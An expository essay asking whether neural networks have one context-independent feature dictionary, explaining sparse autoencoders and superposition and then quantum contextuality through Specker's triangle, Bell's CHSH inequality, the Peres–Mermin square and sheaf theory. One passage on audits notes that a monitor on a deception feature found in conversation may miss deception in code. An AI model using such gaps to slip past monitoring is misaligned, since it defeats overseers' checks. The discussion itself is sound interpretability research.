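# Contextuality and the question of one global feature dictionary for neural networks

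## What would it mean for a neural network to have one global description?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does arithmetic on it and passes on a new list. Engineers design the training procedure, but training determines what each layer computes, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate lists represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out, and many of them use a feature dictionary, which is a fixed vocabulary of properties, such as "mentions tennis" or "is in French", for describing what the network has computed at a given layer. A global dictionary is one whose entries keep the same meaning in every context, where context means the surrounding text, the task or the subject area.

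Some researchers argue that no global dictionary can exist. They borrow the argument from quantum physics, where descriptions can agree wherever they overlap and still not fit into any single description of the whole. Physicists call this contextuality. To judge the argument, a reader needs to know some vocabulary and to distinguish at least three claims that people make with the phrase "one global description".

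### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes one list of numbers for each token. This list is called the activation. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 3,072 entries. An activation x is a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so researchers can describe directions in that space and the angles between them. A token's activation depends on both the token and the text before it, so the word "bank" has a different activation after "she rowed to the" than after "he borrowed from the".

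A neuron is a single entry in such a list, at a layer where individual entries matter because the network applies a function to each one separately. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for entries of this kind. In other places, such as the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, nothing in the architecture singles out one entry over any other direction.

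A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in activation space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. Features are harder to define exactly, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions without committing to any. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that when a researcher strengthens or suppresses a feature, the model's behaviour should change in the matching way.

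Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one feature, but this seems to be rare in language models. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated properties, and they have seen such neurons in almost every model they have looked at. However, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier researchers assumed and rarely add two unrelated concepts to the running total at the same time. A neuron could still add one concept in legal text and another in poetry.

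The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for a great many that are nearly perpendicular. Storing features in nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress inputs made of 20 artificial features, of decreasing importance, into five numbers and then reconstruct the inputs. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU at the output, and with features that were zero most of the time, the network kept more than five, in directions that were no longer perpendicular. This worked because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU can filter out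 small amounts of interference.

Large language models may do the same on a large scale, but Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and polysemanticity alone does not establish it. For example, if two neurons store two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons are polysemantic, even though the features do not outnumber the dimensions and their directions are perpendicular.

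### How a dictionary describes an activation

If features are directions, an activation should be a sum of them, each multiplied by its strength on the current input:

x ≈ Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here d_1, d_2 and so on are the dictionary's directions, or atoms, and f_i(x) is the strength of atom i. For any one input, nearly all the strengths should be zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final. A handful of atoms would describe it (tennis, each player's name, a championship match, an event in England, a lopsided win), though the dictionary may contain hundreds of thousands. A dictionary has a size M, the total number of atoms, and a description length K, the largest number of atoms that any one input needs.

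Sparsity, the requirement that K be small, allows the formula to give each activation a single description. When a dictionary has more atoms than the space has dimensions, the same activation can be written as a combination of atoms in infinitely many ways. But if no combination of 2K or fewer atoms cancels to zero, at most one of those ways uses K or fewer atoms, because subtracting one such description from another would give a combination of at most 2K atoms that does cancel to zero.

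The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the activations at one layer, and train a second, small network to rewrite them. Its encoder computes the strengths, f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where W is a matrix and b a list of offsets that training adjusts. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that atom's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

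‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i(x)|

averaged over the recorded activations. The squared distance rewards accuracy. The second term penalises the total strength in use, and the constant λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Penalising the number of active atoms would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow. The atoms must also have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could shrink every strength and stretch every atom to compensate, lowering the penalty without becoming any sparser. A popular variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest strengths, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

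Training produces atoms without labels. A researcher or another language model then looks at the passages where an atom is strongest and proposes a label. The training objective does not use these labels, and it depends on context only through the choice of text.

### Why one dictionary for all contexts

A global dictionary is appealing because an audit done in one setting would hold in another. Suppose an auditor studies a model in ordinary conversation, finds an atom that tracks deception, and confirms that suppressing it makes the model honest. The company then deploys the model to write code and manage accounts. If the dictionary is global, a monitor on that atom still tracks deception. If the atom tracks something else in code, or if deception there is represented by a different direction, the monitor may miss it.

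Elhage and colleagues say that a complete list of features would supply a "universal quantifier" over the units of a network's computation, so that a researcher could make statements about all of them. Such a statement would be something like "no deception feature takes part in these particular computations", rather than "this model has no deception feature", because any model that understands people will represent deception. Behavioural tests cannot establish this, since they can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent. Barez and colleagues say that one of the main reasons to look inside a model is the need for guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs.

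Dictionaries are already used in real audits. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes how the AI company Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to help assess the model's alignment. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but has now moved much of its effort to safety work with nearer-term benefits. A dictionary that is reliable for one incident is enough to investigate that incident, but a guarantee about all future behaviour needs much more.

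### Existence, uniqueness and adequacy

*Existence* is the claim that some fixed dictionary fits every context, meaning that sparse sums of the same list of atoms reproduce the layer's activations in prose, code, conversation and every other context. It is a weaker claim that each context has a dictionary that fits it, because this leaves open whether the local dictionaries can be merged.

Peng and colleagues give an example of a dictionary that works in one context but does not extend to another. Someone who looks out every day at a tree beside a sidewalk might coin a single word, "sidewalktree", to describe the view. In a forest the word is useless or at best clumsy, because a lone tree has to be described as a "sidewalktree" with a "nosidewalk" added. A dictionary with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" fits both places, though it needs one extra word in the street. So finding different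 dictionaries in different contexts does not by itself count against the existence of a global one, since researchers may have found local abbreviations of a shared vocabulary.

A global dictionary also exists trivially unless we set limits on M, K and the permitted error. A dictionary with one atom for every activation the network will ever produce would fit perfectly with K = 1 but explain nothing.

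*Uniqueness* is the claim that only one dictionary fits, apart from trivial changes such as renumbering or rescaling the atoms. Uniqueness fails on the street alone, because "sidewalktree" fits as well there as the pair "tree" and "sidewalk". More varied data can show which fits better. Peng and colleagues postulate existence and derive from it a theorem that no other dictionary fits as economically if the inputs are varied enough. They state that the theorem "does not prove the existence of atomic features".

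A researcher can speak of *the* features of a model only if its global description is unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe the hope that SAEs would deliver "a unique and complete list of atomic features", and present evidence against it. They add that SAEs may still be useful if researchers choose a size to suit the task. An auditor could use either of two equally good global dictionaries, much as a surveyor can use metres or feet.

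*Adequacy* is the claim that a dictionary of usable size explains what the network computes and keeps its meanings across contexts. Auditors rely on this claim, but a close fit to the activations does not establish it. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that the SAE objective considers only the activations of one layer, not the operations that produce or use them. An atom can therefore help reconstruct x without affecting the model's next step. Barez and colleagues recommend interventions to test whether removing the atom removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone is enough to introduce the concept, and whether it affects only that concept. An atom that passes these tests in conversation but fails them in code counts against adequacy, even if the reconstruction is equally good in both.

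The usable size of a dictionary depends on its purpose. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms, which is far too many for a person to read, though an automated monitor could easily process that many.

Adequacy implies existence, because an adequate dictionary must at least fit. But existence implies neither uniqueness nor adequacy. Evidence that a particular SAE is unstable, or that an atom drifts in meaning, may therefore be good evidence against uniqueness or adequacy without being evidence against existence.

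### The argument against a global dictionary

The case against a single global dictionary starts from the observation that an internal unit often responds to different things in different contexts. Defenders of dictionaries can reply that the strengths f_i(x) depend on all the preceding text, so a dictionary already lets context determine *when* an atom is active. Only the directions and their meanings have to stay fixed. For example, readers need the rest of the sentence to tell what "bank" means, but "financial institution" is the same concept in every sentence that contains it. On this view, a unit that seems to change its meaning is a mixture that a larger or better dictionary would separate.

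Contextuality, if networks have it, would rule out a global dictionary. In the quantum case, physicists have a complete table of results for each set of measurements that they can make together, and the tables agree wherever they overlap. Yet no single joint probability distribution over the values of all the measurements reproduces every table. Adding hidden properties does not help if their values do not depend on the context. If a network's features behaved the same way, no assignment of context-independent meanings would reproduce what the network does, and a global dictionary is such an assignment. The trouble that researchers have had in finding one would then not be evidence that their tools or computing budgets were inadequate.

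Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) come closest to asserting this in full, in *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*. They tested how language models interpret ambiguous words and concluded that "no context-independent assignment of meanings to internal representations" can fully account for the models' interpretations. They say explicitly that ordinary context-sensitivity, in which the context simply influences the outcome, would not be enough to support this conclusion.

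In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Javidnia (2026) also rejects the premise that "a single feature dictionary can explain a layer uniformly across contexts". He proposes replacing it with an atlas, a set of many local descriptions with rules for translating between neighbours. His argument is based on superposition and the geometry of those translations, not on quantum statistics, so either of the two cases could fail without affecting the other.

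Taken literally, the sentence from Agostino and colleagues means that fixed meanings cannot adequately explain a model's behaviour. The slogan that no global dictionary exists is a much stronger claim. To get from the first claim to the second, a critic has to show that a network's features meet the conditions of the quantum theorems, and that the atoms of a dictionary play the role that pre-set measurement values play in physics.

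## What is contextuality in quantum theory?

The quantum theorems concern measurements that nobody can make all at once. In physics, a context is a set of measurements that can be made together on one system. The theorems address whether the tables of results from all the contexts could come from values the system had before anyone measured it. In 1960 the mathematician Ernst Specker described an imaginary case, small enough to check by hand, in which the results could not come from such values.

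### Specker's triangle

Specker told a parable about this, which Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman (2010) translate and analyse in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer*. A seer who does not want his daughter to marry shows each suitor three closed boxes and asks him to predict which contain a gem. The seer then tells him to open two boxes that the suitor predicted were both full or both empty. Such a pair always exists, because there are three boxes and only two possible answers for each. One of the two opened boxes is always full and the other empty. Once two boxes are open, the third will not open.

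Question A is "does the first box contain a gem?", and B and C are the same question about the second and third boxes. The contexts are the three pairs of questions. The two answers in a pair always differ, and yes-no and no-yes are equally likely. Each question therefore gets the answer yes half the time, whichever question accompanies it.

Now suppose that the boxes had definite contents before anyone opened them. There are eight possibilities:

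| A | B | C | A and B disagree | B and C disagree | A and C disagree | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | – | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | ✓ | ✓ | – | 2 |
| yes | no | no | ✓ | – | ✓ | 2 |
| no | yes | yes | ✓ | – | ✓ | 2 |
| no | yes | no | ✓ | ✓ | – | 2 |
| no | no | yes | – | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |
| no | no | no | – | – | – | 0 |

No row has three disagreements. If A differs from B and B differs from C, then A and C must be the same.

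The contents might vary between trials, so an explanation by fixed contents is a joint probability distribution, which gives each of the eight rows a probability. Under any such distribution, the average number of disagreeing pairs is at most 2, so a pair chosen at random disagrees with probability at most 2/3. In the parable that probability is 1, so no joint distribution reproduces the three tables, even though the tables agree about each question taken alone. Contextuality is this absence of a joint distribution. Sheaf theory describes it as a failure to glue local data into one global object.

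Quantum theory does not produce this exact three-box case. It represents each standard measurement by an operator, a kind of matrix, and an experimenter can make two such measurements together exactly when their operators commute, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. If three operators commute in pairs, the experimenter can make all three measurements together. All three boxes could then be opened at once, and their contents would give the missing joint distribution. Larger odd rings of boxes avoid this obstacle. Suppose five boxes form a ring and only neighbours can be opened together. If their contents are fixed, neighbours can disagree at most four-fifths of the time on average, and Liang and colleagues explain how a suitable quantum system exceeds that limit.

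### Bell's experiment

The most famous quantum case comes from John Bell, who published it in 1964. A source prepares a pair of particles and sends one to Alice and the other to Bob, who are far apart. Alice measures either a or a′ on her particle, and Bob measures either b or b′ on his. Every measurement has the outcome 0 or 1. There are four contexts, since each experimenter makes one choice per trial. Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, use the probabilities below, with Alice's outcome first. The last column adds up the two cells in which the outcomes are equal:

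| Context | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 | Outcomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a, b′ | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| a′, b | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| a′, b′ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

A table like this, with one probability distribution over outcomes for each context, is called an empirical model. Quantum theory predicts exactly these probabilities for particles in a suitable entangled state, a joint state that isn't made up of a separate state for each particle. To get these probabilities, Alice and Bob have to measure a and b along the same direction, and a′ and b′ along directions tilted 60 degrees from it on opposite sides.

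Each measurement by itself gives 0 half the time in every context, so the rows agree wherever they overlap. But four cells of the table are enough to show that no joint distribution exists. Suppose every pair of particles carried pre-set values for all four measurements. By the first row, half of the pairs would have a = 0 and b = 0. Each of those pairs would also have at least one of three combinations: a′ = 1 and b = 0, a = 0 and b′ = 1, or a′ = 0 and b′ = 0. The table gives each combination a probability of 1/8, so together they can cover at most 3/8 of the pairs, which is less than the required 1/2.

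Real experiments are noisy, so physicists prefer a test that condenses the table into one number. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt introduced it in 1969, and it is called CHSH after them. Score each trial +1 if the two outcomes are equal and −1 if they differ, and let E(a, b) be the average score in the context a, b. The CHSH value is

S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

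For the table above, the four averages are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, so S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5.

With pre-set values, S cannot be greater than 2. Ding and Sabry (2026), in *The Bell experiment, monadically*, give a short proof. Relabel the outcomes +1 and −1, so that the score of a trial is the product of its two outcomes. For one complete assignment of values to a, a′, b and b′,

S = ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

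If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the reverse is true, so S is always +2 or −2. A joint distribution is a mixture of complete assignments, so its S is an average of these values and must lie between −2 and 2, which rules out 2.5.

Quantum theory allows S to exceed 2.5, up to a maximum of 2√2, or about 2.83. The entangled state above reaches this maximum when the directions a′, b, a and b′ follow one another at steps of 45 degrees. For that state, E is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so S = 3 cos 45° − cos 135° = 2√2. The arithmetic limit is 4, since S combines four numbers between −1 and 1. Rohrlich and Popescu (1995), in *Nonlocality as an axiom for quantum theory*, showed that correlations can reach 4 without allowing Alice and Bob to send each other messages. They replaced the cosine with a curve that stays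 at 1 up to 45 degrees and has fallen to −1 by 135 degrees. Physicists call hypothetical devices that produce such correlations PR boxes.

Experiments have repeatedly confirmed the quantum predictions, and Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics with Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger for this work.

### The Kochen–Specker theorem

Bell's argument relies on a particular entangled state and the statistics of many trials. A second theorem uses neither and derives a contradiction from the measurements alone. Bell published a version in 1966, and Simon Kochen and Specker published theirs in 1967. Asher Peres and David Mermin later found a much simpler proof, the Peres–Mermin square. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, Mermin (1993) recommends spending ten minutes on it in an introductory course.

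Take two particles whose spin, measured along any direction, comes out as +1 or −1. Write X₁ for the spin of particle 1 along the x direction, Y₂ for the spin of particle 2 along the y direction, and so on. A product such as X₁Y₂ is a measurement in its own right, which gives the product of the two spins without giving either spin separately. Arrange nine measurements in a square:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Product of the row |
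|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | X₁ | X₂ | X₁X₂ | +1 |
| Row 2 | Y₂ | Y₁ | Y₁Y₂ | +1 |
| Row 3 | X₁Y₂ | Y₁X₂ | Z₁Z₂ | +1 |
| Product of the column | +1 | +1 | −1 | |

Every row and every column is a context because its operators commute. Operators for different particles always commute. For the same particle, swapping the order of operators for two different directions reverses the sign of their product, so XY = −YX. Swapping X₁X₂ and Y₁Y₂ reverses the sign twice, once for each particle, so these two operators commute. The other pairs in the last row and the last column commute for the same reason.

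The operators also determine the products in the margins. In row 1, X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂ multiply to X₁²X₂², which is 1 because both squares are 1. In column 3, each particle contributes XYZ = i, where i is the square root of −1, so the product is i × i = −1. In row 3, particle 1 contributes XYZ = i and particle 2 contributes YXZ = −i, so the product is +1. The outcomes of measurements made together must obey the same identities as their operators, so measuring column 3 always gives three outcomes whose product is −1, whatever state the particles are in.

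None of the 2⁹ = 512 ways to put a fixed value, +1 or −1, in each of the nine cells satisfies all the row and column constraints. The row constraints require the product of all nine values to be (+1)(+1)(+1) = +1, but the column constraints require it to be (+1)(+1)(−1) = −1. Both can't hold, because the product of ordinary numbers doesn't depend on the order of multiplication.

*Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (Budroni, Cabello and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, explains an inequality that experimenters can use to test this. The quantity tested is the sum of the average products of the three rows and the first two columns, minus the average product of column 3. Any assignment of fixed values violates at least one of the six conditions, so the total is at most 5 − 1 = 4. Quantum theory predicts 6. However, the experimenter has to measure products such as X₁Y₂ directly. Calculating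 X₁Y₂ and Y₁X₂ from four separate spin measurements would require measuring X₁ and Y₁ together, which is impossible, so row 3 would no longer be a context and the contradiction would disappear.

Kochen and Specker's proof uses 117 directions in ordinary three-dimensional space. These directions can't all be marked 0 or 1 so that any three mutually perpendicular directions include exactly one 1, as the measurements on a certain kind of particle require. In four dimensions, 18 directions are enough to rule out such a marking. They form nine contexts, each a set of four mutually perpendicular directions, and every direction belongs to exactly two contexts. One 1 per context would make nine 1s in total, but the total must be even because each direction marked 1 is counted twice.

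### What the theorems exclude and what they allow

Both theorems exclude values that are fixed in advance and independent of context. In the square, X₁ belongs to row 1 and column 1, and the proof assumes it has the same value in both. Mermin calls this assumption non-contextuality.

Adding chance to the hidden values does not explain contextuality. In a hidden-variable model, each system has an unobserved state that helps determine its outcomes. Abramsky and Brandenburger allow this state to fix only the probability of each outcome, as long as that probability is the same in every context and the outcomes are independent given the state. They prove that such a model exists exactly when a joint distribution exists.

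Values that depend on context remain possible. Bell raised this objection to his own 1966 theorem as soon as he had proved it. Measuring X₁ together with X₂ takes different equipment from measuring it together with Y₂, and he saw no reason to assume that the result was independent of the rest of the apparatus. David Bohm had published a theory of this kind in 1952, in which particles always have definite positions and the wave function guides their motion. The theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics for every experiment, but the outcome of a measurement can depend on what else an experimenter measures, even far away.

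Mermin grants Bell's point but does not consider non-contextuality a silly assumption. If an experimenter ignores the other outcomes, the statistics of X₁ are the same in both arrangements. The obvious explanation is that both arrangements reveal the same value. In a theory with context-dependent values, the match is an unexplained coincidence.

Bell's experiment gives a stronger reason to assume that context makes no difference. When Bob changes his measurement, he changes only equipment that is far from Alice, so an effect on her outcome would require action at a distance. Bell's theorem therefore assumes locality instead of non-contextuality. Locality means that distant choices do not affect an outcome.

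Ding and Sabry wrote the experiment as a computer program in which each assumption behind the limit of 2 is a property of the code. First, the program draws the boxes' hidden instructions without information about which measurements Alice and Bob will choose. Second, neither box's outcome depends on the other side's choice. Third, the two outcomes are independent given the instructions and the choices. A model that exceeds 2 must lack at least one of these properties. Bohm's theory lacks the second, while Ding and Sabry's simulated quantum boxes and PR boxes lack the third.

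### No-signalling, and why context-sensitivity is not enough

In Bell's table, the probabilities for a measurement's outcomes are the same in every row that includes it, so they do not depend on what else anyone measures with it. Physicists call this condition no-signalling. For Alice's outcome x, it requires P(x | a, b) = P(x | a, b′). If it failed, Bob could send Alice a message by choosing between b and b′, and she could read it from her own results over many trials. Abramsky and Brandenburger prove that quantum theory satisfies the condition for every family of contexts made of commuting measurements, whether or not the measurements are far apart.

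If signalling is allowed, a high CHSH value is easy to produce without quantum physics. Ding and Sabry give two boxes a shared memory. Alice's box records which measurement she chose and always outputs −1. Bob's box reads the memory and outputs +1 if the choices were a′ and b′, and −1 otherwise. The outputs are equal in three contexts and opposite in the fourth, so S = 4. This setup involves signalling because Bob's result for b′ depends on Alice's choice, and is −1 when she chooses a and +1 when she chooses a′.

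A table with signalling cannot have a joint distribution. If it had one, the probability of Bob's outcome would be a sum over the same complete assignments whatever Alice measured, so it could not change with her choice. In the shared-memory example, Bob's results already show that Alice's choice influences his box, so we learn nothing more from the absence of a joint distribution. For this reason, Abramsky and Brandenburger consider only tables that satisfy no-signalling.

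The shared-memory boxes are context-sensitive, meaning that the context has an ordinary causal influence on the outcome. Contextuality, by contrast, is a property of a whole set of tables, and no single shift in the probabilities can establish it. The CHSH value cannot tell the two apart by itself, since boxes that communicate and PR boxes both reach 4:

| System | S | Is no-signalling satisfied? | Does a joint distribution exist? |
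|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes with pre-set answers | between −2 and 2 | yes | yes |
| Boxes with a shared memory | 4 | no | no, because of the signalling |
| The Bell table | 2.5 | yes | no |
| PR boxes | 4 | yes | no |

Context-sensitivity can also produce contextual statistics without signalling. Liang and colleagues note that the seer could hide a mechanism under his table to insert and remove gems. If the mechanism waits until the suitor has chosen two boxes, then tosses a fair coin to decide which of them gets a gem, it reproduces all three of Specker's tables. The theorem's conclusion is still correct, because the boxes have no fixed contents that would explain the results, but the mechanism is classical. In Bell's experiment, the distance between Alice and Bob counts against such a mechanism. When all the measurements act on one small system, there is no such distance, and a classical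 system could imitate contextuality if measuring one property disturbed another.

Experimenters therefore have to check how much their measurements disturb one another, and assume that a measurement reveals the same property in both of its contexts. Budroni and colleagues write that nobody can currently conceive of a quantum experiment that shows contextuality without additional assumptions, and they trace the difficulty to whether the property is the same in both contexts. If "X₁ measured with X₂" and "X₁ measured with Y₂" are different properties, they can have different values, and the contradiction in the square disappears.

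## How does sheaf theory describe local facts that do not fit together?

Specker's triangle, Bell's experiment and the Peres–Mermin square each required a separate argument. Abramsky and Brandenburger showed that all three have the same structure, which they defined using sheaf theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when data about the parts of something combine into data about the whole. Their definitions don't involve particles or operators, so they apply to any system that has measurements, outcomes and a rule about which measurements can be made together.

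### The definitions, applied to Specker's triangle

A scenario consists of a finite set X of measurements, a set O of outcomes and a list M of contexts. The contexts are the largest sets of measurements that an experimenter can make together, and every measurement belongs to at least one of them. For Specker's triangle,

X = {A, B, C}, O = {yes, no}, M = {{A, B}, {B, C}, {A, C}}

A *section* over a set of measurements assigns one outcome to each of them. For example, "A yes, B no" is one of the four sections over {A, B}. Restricting a section to a smaller set means dropping the other measurements, so "A yes, B no" restricted to {A} is "A yes". A section over all of X is a complete assignment, and the triangle has eight of these.

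Suppose we choose one section for each context, and these sections agree wherever two contexts overlap. Then exactly one complete assignment restricts to all of them, and we can find it by copying each measurement's outcome from any context that contains it. A *presheaf* is a rule that attaches data to every set of measurements, with a consistent way to restrict the data to smaller sets. Sections form a *sheaf*, which is a presheaf where data that agree on their overlaps always glue together in exactly one way.

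Most experiments give different outcomes on different trials, so the framework replaces single sections with probability distributions over sections. To restrict a distribution d to a smaller set U, take its marginal, which means adding up the probabilities of all the sections that look the same on U:

d|U (s) = Σ d(s′), summed over every section s′ that restricts to s

In the triangle, the distribution for {A, B} assigns probability 1/2 to "A yes, B no" and 1/2 to "A no, B yes", so its marginal on A assigns probability 1/2 to "yes".

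An empirical model has one distribution e_c for each context c. It is a *compatible family* if any two contexts c and c′ give the same marginal on the measurements they share:

e_c|c∩c′ = e_c′|c∩c′

This is the no-signalling condition, which the triangle satisfies. A *global section* is a distribution d over complete assignments with d|c = e_c for every context c, which makes it the joint distribution of the quantum theorems. A model is contextual if it is a compatible family with no global section.

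The triangle has no global section, because each of its eight complete assignments gives at least two questions the same answer, which its tables never allow. Distributions therefore form a presheaf but not a sheaf. Abramsky and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Effect-valued measurement models and contextuality*, locate contextuality in this step from single outcomes to distributions. Local distributions can also glue together in more than one way. Suppose each of the three questions is answered yes with probability one half, and the answers to any two are independent. One global section makes all three answers independent, while another makes C yes exactly when A and B agree. Both give the same table for every pair, so the contexts do not determine which is correct.

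Allowing negative weights would remove the obstruction. Abramsky and Brandenburger proved that an empirical model has a global section with positive or negative weights exactly when it satisfies no-signalling. For the triangle, one solution gives 1/4 to each of the six mixed assignments and −1/4 to "all yes" and "all no". The weights add up to 1, "A yes, B yes" gets 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and "A yes, B no" gets 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, as required. But an assignment cannot occur −1/4 of the time, so these weights do not describe possible contents of the boxes.

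### Three strengths of contextuality

Bell's table is contextual only because of its exact probabilities. This is *probabilistic* contextuality, the weakest kind. If we record only which outcomes are possible, the one restriction left is that a and b are equal, so each possible outcome in a context belongs to some complete assignment that is possible in every context.

*Logical* contextuality is already visible in the list of possible outcomes. Lucien Hardy found a quantum experiment with the same four contexts and this pattern:

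| Context | 0,0 | 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| a, b′ | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| a′, b | impossible | possible | possible | possible |
| a′, b′ | possible | possible | possible | impossible |

Alice and Bob sometimes find a = 0 and b = 0. If the values were fixed in advance, the second row would then force b′ = 1 and the third would force a′ = 1, but the last row rules out that combination. So the outcome a = 0, b = 0 does not extend to a complete assignment. Other outcomes do, such as a = 1, b = 1, because the assignment a = 1, a′ = 0, b = 1, b′ = 0 is possible in all four rows.

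*Strong* contextuality means that no complete assignment of values gives a possible outcome in every context. Specker's triangle is strongly contextual, since no assignment makes all three pairs disagree. Quantum theory can't produce the triangle, but it does produce strong contextuality with three particles in a state that Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger described. An experimenter measures X or Y on each particle and gets 0 or 1. Measuring X on all three always gives an even number of 1s, and measuring X on one particle and Y on the other two always gives an odd number. If the six measurements had fixed values, the total number of 1s across these four contexts would be even, because each measurement appears in two of them. But the total has to be odd, because it is the sum of one even number and three odd numbers.

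Each strength implies the weaker ones:

| Example | Does a joint distribution exist? | Does every possible outcome extend to a complete assignment? | Is any complete assignment possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's table (probabilistic) | no | yes | yes |
| Hardy's table (logical) | no | no | yes |
| Specker's triangle (strong) | no | no | no |

### The contextual fraction

Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, turned this hierarchy into a scale from 0 to 1. They asked how much of an empirical model e a non-contextual model can account for, and split e into two parts:

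e = λ e_NC + (1 − λ) e′

Here e_NC is non-contextual and e′ is any model that satisfies no-signalling. The contextual fraction is 1 minus the largest possible λ.

A computer can find this λ with a linear programme, which is an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all weighted sums. Give each complete assignment g a weight b(g) ≥ 0. Then maximise Σ b(g), subject to one constraint for every section s over every context c:

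Σ b(g) ≤ e_c(s), summed over every g that restricts to s

The weights don't have to account for all of the data, but they can't give any outcome a higher probability than its observed frequency. If they add up to 1, they form a global section.

The triangle has eight weights and twelve constraints. Six constraints have 0 on the right-hand side, one for each way that a pair of answers can be equal. Every assignment makes at least one pair of answers equal, so every weight is 0 and the contextual fraction is 1. A model has a contextual fraction of 1 exactly when it is strongly contextual.

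Bell's table has a contextual fraction of 1/4. The table is a mixture of a non-contextual model with a CHSH value of 2, weighted 3/4, and a PR box with a value of 4, weighted 1/4, so its CHSH value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. No split has a larger non-contextual part, because Abramsky and colleagues proved that the contextual fraction is at least as large as the violation of any Bell inequality, measured as a share of the largest conceivable violation. For CHSH, that share is (2.5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1/4. They also proved that some Bell inequality always reaches the fraction exactly, and that the dual of the linear programme can be used to find that inequality.

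### When gluing must succeed

Some arrangements of contexts rule out contextuality whatever the probabilities are. Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, characterised these arrangements for use in game theory. To apply his test, one deletes every measurement that belongs to only one context, then deletes any context whose remaining measurements all belong to another context, and repeats both steps until nothing more can be deleted. If no measurements remain, the contexts overlap without cycles and every compatible family has a global section. If some remain, at least one compatible family has no global section.

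The triangle differs from a chain of three contexts, {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A′}. In the chain, only the first context contains A. Deleting A leaves {B}, which is removed because the second context already contains it. Now only the second context contains B, and deleting B leaves {C}, which is removed because the third context contains it. Only the third context remains, so both of its questions can be deleted too. In the triangle, every question belongs to two contexts, so none can be deleted and the test can't start.

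Budroni and colleagues describe how to build a joint distribution by gluing tables along their overlaps. For the chain, it is

P(A, B, C, A′) = P(A, B) × P(B, C) × P(C, A′) / (P(B) × P(C))

with probability 0 wherever the denominator is 0. In other words, draw A and B from the first table, then draw C from the second table given B, and finally draw A′ from the third table given C. With Specker's probabilities, if A is yes, then B is no, C is yes and A′ is no. All three tables come out right, but A and A′ always disagree. The chain allows this because A and A′ are different questions. Closing the chain into a triangle means declaring them to be the same question, and then the global section is lost.

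An experiment on a ring of five measurements shows how much this identification can matter. *ConteXtuAlity* (Vallée, 2026) reanalyses data from Lapkiewicz and colleagues, whose apparatus for the first measurement differed between its two contexts. If both versions count as one measurement, the ring is closed and the linear programme gives a contextual fraction of 0.447. If they count as two, the ring opens into a chain and the fraction falls to 0.065. By Vorob'ev's theorem, the chain's fraction would be 0 if neighbouring tables agreed exactly. The 0.065 equals the signalling fraction, the share of the data that no compatible family can account for.

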